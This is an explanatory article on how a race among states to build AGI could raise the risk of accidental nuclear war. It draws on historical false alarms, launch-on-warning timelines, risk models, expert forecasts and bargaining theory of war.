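# Accidental nuclear war as an indirect existential risk from artificial general intelligence

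## What accidental nuclear war is, and why it counts as an indirect risk from AGI

Accidental nuclear war is nuclear war that starts from a false alarm, a malfunction, an unauthorised act or an escalation that neither side intended. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans; superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. AGI could contribute to a nuclear war indirectly, without attacking anyone. If governments come to believe that the first state to build AGI will hold a decisive advantage, competition to build it could destabilise relations between nuclear-armed states, and a resulting crisis could end in a war that nobody planned. The AI systems might behave exactly as their developers intend, or might not even exist yet, since the expectation of AGI could be enough to start the competition.

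Much of the literature on catastrophic risk from AI is about AI takeover, in which a system that people cannot control acts against them. Accidental nuclear war is an indirect risk because the weapons, orders and mistakes would come largely from human institutions that predate AGI by decades.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. They adopt a later definition by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers an unrecoverable collapse of society as well as extinction.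 A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left survivors able to rebuild would not meet this definition, even though it would be the worst event in recorded history.

### Four ways a nuclear war can start

A nuclear war can start from a false alarm or a malfunction. Sensors, computers or people report an attack that is not happening, and the supposed victim retaliates. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that nobody had fired. A war can also start from an unauthorised act, when someone with physical control of a weapon uses it without a valid order. For example, a missile unit commander who is under bombardment and has lost contact with the capital might fire on his own judgement.

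Inadvertent escalation, by contrast, starts with deliberate military action below the nuclear level and ends in nuclear use that nobody sought. The brief war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 suggests how this could happen. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's announcement *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, and the fighting stopped. But a state whose nuclear bases come under conventional attack may be unable to tell whether the attacker wants to win a limited battle or to strip it of its nuclear weapons, and it may have little time to find out.

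The remaining possibility is a deliberate attack, in which a government decides to use nuclear weapons, as the United States did against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

Accidental nuclear war here means war that results from a false alarm, a malfunction, an unauthorised act or inadvertent escalation, but not from a deliberate attack. Such a war can still begin with an order, since a leader who believes a false alarm may issue a lawful and considered command to fire. A pre-emptive strike, which a state makes because it believes that an enemy attack is imminent or under way, also starts an accidental war if that belief is false, even though the strike is intentional.

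A preventive war, by contrast, is deliberate. A state starts one because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now, whether or not its rival is planning anything. Preventive war still bears on accidents, because an AGI race could give a state the motive for it, and the fear of it changes how states behave long before anyone attacks. A government that suspects its rival of considering a preventive strike has reason to raise the alert level of its forces, move weapons out of their bases, and perhaps let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. These precautions make a surprise attack harder, but they also make it more likely that a mistaken report or a disobedient officer will cause harm.

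The leading state may not be able to reassure its rivals either. It could promise never to use AGI to disarm or coerce them, but once it has AGI, they may have no way to hold it to that promise, and everyone can see this in advance. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

### Deterrence, warning and command

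Nuclear-armed states rely on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would find unbearable. The threat is credible only if the victim could still carry it out after the attack, an ability called second-strike capability. States usually rely on submarines for this because they are hard to find. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, note that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted missile submarines early, on the argument that their relative invulnerability brings stability. But they add that a submarine carrying modern missiles close to another country's shores can hit targets there much faster than a land-based intercontinental missile could, which leaves less time to judge a warning.

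Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable because an attacker knows where they are and could try to destroy them on the ground. One answer is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This supports deterrence by making it harder for an enemy to count on a disarming first strike. But it also makes retaliation depend on the sensors being right, and no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

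China, which long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, may be moving in this direction. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Department of Defense has assessed since 2022 that China is implementing an "early warning counterstrike" strategy akin to launch on warning. In its 2025 report, the Department wrote that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile in 90 seconds, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. These are American assessments of a secretive programme, and Kristensen and Korda believe that China still keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage.

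Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to oversee its nuclear weapons and order their use. An NC3 system must ensure that weapons fire when the proper authority orders it, even during an attack, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim can easily undermine the other. For instance, giving more people the authority to launch keeps a launch possible if the capital is lost, but it also increases the number of people who could start a war.

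AI is already present in many NC3 systems, though outsiders know little about where. Kristensen and Korda say that analysts assume its main role is in support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not yet in the high-risk areas of launch authority, targeting and crisis decision support. Given the secrecy, this is only an assumption. AI also would not need formal authority over weapons to influence their use. People show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so a system that only summarises sensor data could shape the decision of an officer who formally has the final say.

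### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The table below gives SIPRI's estimates of the world's warheads. Each row is a subset of the row above it.

| Warheads in January 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total, including retired warheads | 12,187 |
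| In military stockpiles for potential use | about 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high operational alert | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The bottom row matters most for accidental war because crews can launch the warheads on high alert almost at once, whereas nobody can fire one from central storage within minutes of a false alarm. Nearly all the warheads on high alert belong to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and the United Kingdom. China and India may occasionally put a few on alert.

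The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads over the year, though they attribute part of the change in Russia's figures to new information about existing forces. China's arsenal rose from about 600 warheads to about 620, of which perhaps 34 at most were with operational forces. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

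Arms control has meanwhile weakened. New START, the treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a final document for the third time in a row.

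It is not obvious how much the expiry of New START adds to the danger of an accident. Arms control can help prevent accidents through inspections, exchanges of data and contact between officials, but a cap on warheads does not stop a sensor from failing. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The expiry did end the treaty declarations that gave outside analysts official data on American and Russian deployments. However, on the day the treaty ended, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had been suspended since 2021, and a working channel between commanders may do more to stop a false alarm than a numerical limit would.

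Most recently, on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

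### From an AGI race to a nuclear launch

Researchers use the term "risk factor" for something that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being its immediate cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who take the term from Ord, also apply it to anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a danger. Their example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones.

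They apply the idea to AI with a causal diagram that links current and near-term AI systems to the recognised sources of existential risk through AI's effects on power relations, cybersecurity and public information. The diagram's path to nuclear war runs through relations between states. An AI arms race heightens tension between two nuclear powers, and if the competition gets out of control and becomes military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. Advances in cyber operations could add to the danger if one state gets better at protecting its own secrets or at reading its adversary's.

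This analysis identifies possible causes without estimating their strength. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that tension between states bears on five of the six sources of risk in their diagram, but they call any ranking drawn from it "speculative at best". They also mostly set aside the benefits of AI, so they cannot determine whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk on balance. They explicitly do not assume AGI. Extending their argument to AGI requires the further premise that states would see AGI as a much larger prize or threat than present systems and would compete harder for it. This is plausible, but governments may see AGI differently.

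Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss a first strike without distinguishing accidents from deliberate attacks. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, come closer to the accidental case. Their examples include automated border patrols that mistakenly start firing on one another and a conflict-prediction system that wrongly warns of an imminent attack. They argue that even with people still in charge, automation could make errors more likely by speeding up military decisions and making them more complex.

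Put together, these arguments give a chain of five links:

1. States race to build AGI, or to keep a rival from building it first.
2. The race brings nuclear-armed states into a crisis. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest data centres, semiconductor plants and raw materials as possible flash points.
3. Something triggers a decision about nuclear use, such as a false alarm, an unauthorised act, or a conventional or cyber attack that the other side misreads.
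4. A leader or commander launches nuclear weapons.
5. The war has global consequences, which may or may not amount to an existential catastrophe.

The chain can break at any link. For a given period, and leaving aside launches that happen outside a crisis, one can write the risk as a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(crisis) × P(trigger | crisis) × P(launch | trigger) × P(existential outcome | launch)

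The vertical bar means "given", and each term assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Nuclear powers had crises and false alarms long before anyone was racing to build AGI, so the risk added by the race is only the difference between the product with the race and the product without it.

That difference could be negative. Clarke and Whittlestone mention machine translation that helps adversaries find common ground, mechanisms that reward states for sharing truthful information, and AI tools for drafting binding commitments, possibly including contracts for nuclear disarmament. Such tools would act on the same links as the dangers. For example, if a race doubled the chance of a serious crisis, but better analysis of sensor data halved the chance that a crisis produced a trigger, the overall risk would not change.

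## How a false alarm could lead to a launch

False alarms have happened many times without causing a launch. For one to start a nuclear war, sensors would have to register something that looks like an attack, officers would have to fail to find another explanation, and a leader would have to believe the warning and order a launch, all within a short time. Most of what is publicly known about this sequence concerns the United States in the 1970s and 1980s.

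### The warning sequence

A satellite would normally detect an attack first, by the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on American false alarms, puts the warning time from satellites at 25 to 30 minutes and from the older early-warning radars at about 15. One American radar system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

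*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes what happens next at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning system. A signal from one sensor system prompts a Missile Display Conference, in which operators look for an innocent explanation, which usually takes a few minutes to find. The United States held between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second sensor system confirms the signal, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. There were either two of these or none in each of those years. If NORAD then has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, and officers brief the president and the secretary of defense.

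The president, who alone can order an American nuclear launch, must then choose between firing at once and waiting to see whether the attack is real. Waiting is risky because a real attack could destroy missiles in their silos and cut the communications needed for a coordinated response. The president must also leave time for the order to reach the launch crews while they can still act on it. During a false alarm in 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide.

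The time available to decide depends on where the missiles seem to come from and how much evidence a state demands. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a cautious form of launch on warning, which requires both satellites and radar to report an attack, from a quicker form that requires only one of them. They assume that the United States and Russia follow the cautious rule in normal times and the quicker one in a crisis, though both governments keep their real practice vague. The table gives the paper's estimates of the minutes left for an informed decision, based on a 1986 study by Michael Wallace and colleagues. Each entry shows the most likely value, with the range in brackets.

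| Apparent attack | Satellites and radar must agree | One of them is enough |
|---|---|---|
| On the United States, from land | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 20 (15 to 25.5) |
| On the United States, from a submarine | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
| On Russia, from land | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| On Russia, from a submarine | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

A crisis can also make a false alarm more convincing. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, which here means the prior judgement of how likely an attack was. If any two of these pointed to an attack, NORAD had high confidence in it, so a severe crisis and a single faulty sensor could together have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. In a crisis, officers could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor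 as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have disabled it.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). NORAD had been testing a computer with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Press reports blamed a member of staff for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The alarm ended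 when officers found that other warning systems showed no launches.

The best-known detail of that night comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later became secretary of defense. According to Gates, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and even the date is uncertain, since Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places the call in June 1980.

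There were three more false alarms in May and June 1980. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown traced all three to a multiplexer, a part of NORAD's computer system that combined several streams of data into one. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes. NORAD's computer regularly sent other commands a message giving the number of missiles launched, normally zero. The fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the message showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed nothing unusual and commanders called off the alert. Engineers then changed the program to catch the error if it came back, but the change did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June.

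The Pentagon blamed a worn-out 46-cent circuit and "faulty message design". But Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Later that month the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued procedures for confirming a warning before moving forces or raising their readiness, according to a military document published by the National Security Archive.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system raised a false alarm when it registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the exhaust of American missiles. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Ground radar detected no attack. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equal to a Threat Assessment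 Conference that went no further.

The 1995 alarm got further, reaching President Boris Yeltsin, even though relations were much better. Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the crews never received the notice. Yeltsin held off while officers tracked the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which early-warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response.

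Ordinary objects can also mislead sensors. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and signaled a missile attack. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and NORAD held a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

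### How close did they come to a launch?

Brown warned Carter that there could be more false alerts, but said that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, left no chance of an irreversible mistake. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the columnist Huessy uses a Senate report from the time to reject the claim that the alarms nearly led the United States to war. The American record gives this view some support. The errors in November 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers, not sensors, and officers found them by checking the computers against the sensors. The military's precautions were reversible, and no American alarm is known to have reached a Missile Attack Conference.

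Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the same errors could have had worse results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if political tension had been higher, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He also thinks that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting deeper flaws in the command system. Blair worries that American war plans in the late 1970s came to include launching while under attack, which weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was real. Marshall Shulman, a State Department official under Carter, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

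Another danger was that each side would react to the other's precautions. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether another one could set off a chain reaction in which Soviet officers saw American forces go on alert and responded in kind. A defence official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Shulman thought the White House's reply was insulting.

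Brown and Huessy have the stronger case about 1979 and 1980, since officers found the errors before any president had to decide. But none of these four episodes took place during a confrontation as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they are weak evidence that the same checks would work in such a crisis.

### Why a crisis makes the same alarm more dangerous

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the political setting matters. Imagine a sensor that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.01% of the checks it makes when there is no attack. These figures are invented, as are the ones that follow. The probability that an alarm is real is:

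P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose the chance of an attack at any check in quiet times is one in a million. The formula then gives the chance that an alarm is real as 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.0001), or about 1%. Roughly 99 alarms in 100 would be false, so officers would be right to look for a fault first.

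Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1%. If the same sensor then gives the same alarm, the probability that the attack is real is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.000099), or about 99%. A leader who accepted that figure would have strong reason to believe the alarm.

If the 1% is accurate, the leader is right to take the alarm seriously. But frightened leaders may overestimate the chance of attack. If the true chance is still one in a million but a leader believes it is 1%, the leader will be about 99% sure that each alarm is real, even though about 99 in 100 will be false. An AGI race could lead to such overestimates if it convinced governments that their rivals had a motive to strike first.

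In this example, the crisis has about the same effect as a second sensor. In peacetime, two independent alarms would raise the chance of a real attack from one in a million to about 99%. Blair described a similar practice, in which strategic intelligence counted as much as a radar. The weakness of that practice is that political tension, unlike a second radar, provides no new information about whether missiles are in the air. Two sensors are also much less useful if one fault can affect both. In 1979, screens at several commands showed the same false attack because they all relied on NORAD's computers.

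AI could make false alarms rarer by improving the analysis of sensor data. But leaders would then have good reason to trust the alarms that remained, which could make a rare error harder to catch.

### A model of the whole sequence

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. They call this "inadvertent nuclear war", though "inadvertent" has a different meaning in "inadvertent escalation". They used a fault tree, a method that engineers apply to accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

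In the model, a false alarm during a calm period leads to a launch only if it reaches the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, officers pass it up to the leader, and the leader decides to fire. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor can also lead to a launch if nobody explains it before the time for a decision runs out. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

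The model treats false alarms as random events that arrive at a constant average rate. To find the yearly rate of mistaken launches, x, one multiplies the rate of each kind of alarm by the probabilities of the later failures and adds up the results. The probability of at least one mistaken launch in t years is then:

P = 1 − e^(−xt)

The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to explain an alarm. The model's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, an American leader would have about 20 minutes if an attack appeared to come from land, so about 0.3% of false alarms would remain unexplained. If the attack appeared to come from a submarine, the leader would have just over three minutes, and about 40% would remain unexplained.

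These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of a US–Russia crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, counted as one crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
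| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm in calm times | Anything from 0 to 1, averaging one in three | One case, in 1995, with no launch |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, averaging one in two | No cases |

In the June 2013 preprint of the paper, the average estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch each year is 2% and the median is 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. About half of the risk comes from calm periods. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. In both versions, familiar kinds of false alarm contribute far more to the risk than terrorism does.

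The last two inputs in the table are the weakest. Barrett and colleagues had almost no cases to go on, so they used a standard statistical method for events that have never happened. It implies that even in calm times, a leader who received a top-level false alarm would launch one time in three. Real leaders might be much more cautious. The alarm rates are also more than 40 years old because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs, including the chance of a crisis, are probably too high, but that the model may still underestimate the total because it leaves out many ways a system can fail. They advise focusing more on the ranges and trends than on any single figure.

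The historical record does little to narrow the range of estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without a mistaken launch, from 1975 to 2012, cast serious doubt only on models with estimates above about 8% a year. If the risk had been 2% a year, there would still have been a 47% chance of no mistaken launch in that period.

### What forecasters think

Asking experts directly gives lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute carried out the largest systematic survey of nuclear experts so far, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024). The respondents were 110 experts, 41 "superforecasters" with strong records of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the American public. They estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people, by accident or on purpose, within a five-year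 period before 2045.

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a nuclear detonation by 2030 caused by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack, as defined by Barrett and colleagues. The median expert put it at 1.3% and the median superforecaster at 0.1%. The expert figure is roughly 0.2% a year for the whole world, well below the model's median of 0.9% a year for the United States and Russia alone. Experts put the chance of a deliberate attack at 1%, about the same as for a mistaken one, while superforecasters thought a deliberate attack was five times as likely as a mistaken one.

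Estimates from earlier surveys varied widely. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, though that does not prove a 20% forecast wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters.

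More recent work suggests that estimates of the risk differ widely, which a single figure doesn't show. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters at three workshops estimated how imaginary crises in 2029 might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. The study found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty". It also cites an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest.

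Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally agreed that a conflict would most probably turn nuclear through a deliberate test or demonstration explosion. They disagreed about how likely inadvertent escalation was. False alarms may therefore not be the main danger, although the workshops also suggested that discouraging states from putting nuclear forces on alert could help prevent an all-out war.

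### Gaining time, and the risk to deterrence

The most direct way to give leaders more time is to end launch on warning. A state that would wait for warheads to land before retaliating could not start a war because of a moon echo or a faulty chip. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argued that American and Russian missiles should be taken off high alert, since being able to launch them within minutes greatly increased the risk of a mistake with "no appreciable benefits to national security".

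Barrett and colleagues tested two less drastic measures in their model. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig proposed the other measure, which is to take forces off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. If both countries did this half the time, the risk would fall by about half.

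The main objection is that slower retaliation could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might again hope to destroy silo-based missiles on the ground. If missiles were taken off alert, returning them to alert in a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack. Podvig's proposal is meant to preserve deterrence by hiding when missiles are off alert, but it would fail if one side learned to detect this. Keeping submarines at a distance could also make it easier to plan a surprise attack by moving them closer in secret. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that the effect of both measures on deliberate war needs study before anyone recommends them.

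The survey by Williams and colleagues found a similar worry about ending the American president's sole authority to launch. Most respondents thought that requiring a second person's approval would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, arguing that it would slow the response in a crisis and make American threats less credible. Respondents preferred a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25%. The next most popular measure was for each state to review its own systems for ways they could cause an accidental or mistaken launch, with an estimated reduction of 20%. Neither of these two measures would require a state to give up launch on warning.

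The case for launch on warning is weaker for a country whose submarines could survive a first strike, because it could still retaliate after losing its silos. A country that doubts its submarines would survive has more reason to fire quickly.

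## How a race to AGI could bring nuclear powers to a crisis

A false alarm is far more likely to end in a launch during a severe crisis than in quiet times. A race to AGI could bring on such a crisis if one nuclear power believed, rightly or wrongly, that another was about to gain a permanent lead.

### Why a state might fear a rival's AGI

The fear starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do most AI research, they can help build better systems, which do the research faster still. They could also design better chips and help produce more of them. A country a few months ahead when this process began might soon have the equivalent of a lead of many years in weapons, cyber operations and industry.

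*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several predictions about the effects of advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, think the world will likely make a century's worth of progress in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Other writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

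*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on how credible enthusiasts' expectations of AGI are. One contributor, the political scientist Karl Mueller, lists what they expect AGI to give its owner: weapons that nobody can defend against, a defence against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate an adversary's politics.

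Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that AGI would bring such dominance. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories and thousands of decisions before an army could use it. A much larger economy also wouldn't let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

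It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little in its public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American talk of a race could push it into one. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then use the technology more effectively than they do. But he also argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how fast it is really approaching.

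### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

Fearon's earlier theory of war helps to explain what such beliefs could lead to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, since both sides know that war will be costly and both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting.

Suppose that states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both would prefer any peaceful division in which A's share lies between these limits:

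p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

If state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each state would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, both are better off with any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of it. An explanation of war has to show why they don't make such a deal. Fearon offers three possible explanations. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, applies them to the coming of AGI. He uses "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that military technology changes very fast.

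The first obstacle is the commitment problem, which arises because no world government can make a state keep its word. Cotton-Barratt points out that many international commitments hold because states deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a breach. A state far enough ahead in AI to prevent retaliation would have no punishment to fear. Foreseeing this, its rival might conclude that it had no better option than to start a war while it still could.

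Governments also have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and they have reasons to mislead others about both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they underestimated its army. Japan could not just tell them it was stronger than they thought, because they had no reason to believe the claim. If it had explained how it planned to win, it would have lost much of its advantage.

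Cotton-Barratt expects faster technological change would increase the amount and value of such secrets. A state with a hidden technological advantage might be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its enemy a chance to learn and respond. A state might also go to war because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to gain an insurmountable lead. AI could also reduce these risks. AI systems might act as trusted arms inspectors that confirm certain facts about a military programme without revealing the rest, and better espionage could help each side understand the other more accurately.

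Fearon's remaining explanation is that the thing in dispute cannot be divided. He finds this less convincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Cotton-Barratt agrees that indivisible issues seldom cause wars, but he can imagine new indivisible issues, such as a dispute between a state that wants to build powerful AI and another that wants nobody to build it.

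Leaders can also start wars that are against their country's interests. Cotton-Barratt thinks a takeoff would make such errors more likely, because leaders would be under stress and have no similar events to learn from. A dictator who hoped that AI would let him rule without human supporters might care less about how unpopular a nuclear war would be. Frightened populations might become more attached to national sovereignty, making it harder for their governments to accept an international body with real powers.

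Cotton-Barratt sorts these dangers into two groups. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that every state has an interest in maintaining. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it. They may misunderstand their position and demand too much, or the arrangement may be too complicated and unfamiliar for them to learn to trust it in time.

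He places all of Fearon's mechanisms in the first group, although private information fits the second at least as well. In Fearon's account, two states with secrets could fight because they cannot find a deal, even when one exists that both would keep. The difference matters for policy because better analysis and communication can help leaders find a deal, but cannot make a state keep a promise that it will later have good reason to break.

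Cotton-Barratt does not claim to know how much a takeoff would change the risk of nuclear war. He writes that, from a distance, a tenfold fall might seem as likely as a tenfold rise. If the two were equally likely, the expected risk would be about five times today's, since the average of 0.1 and 10 is 5.05.

The theory also cannot predict when a war will happen. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon himself accepts that secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, while war is not. His mechanisms can show how an AGI race might make war more likely, but something else would have to start the war.

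### When it pays to attack a rising rival

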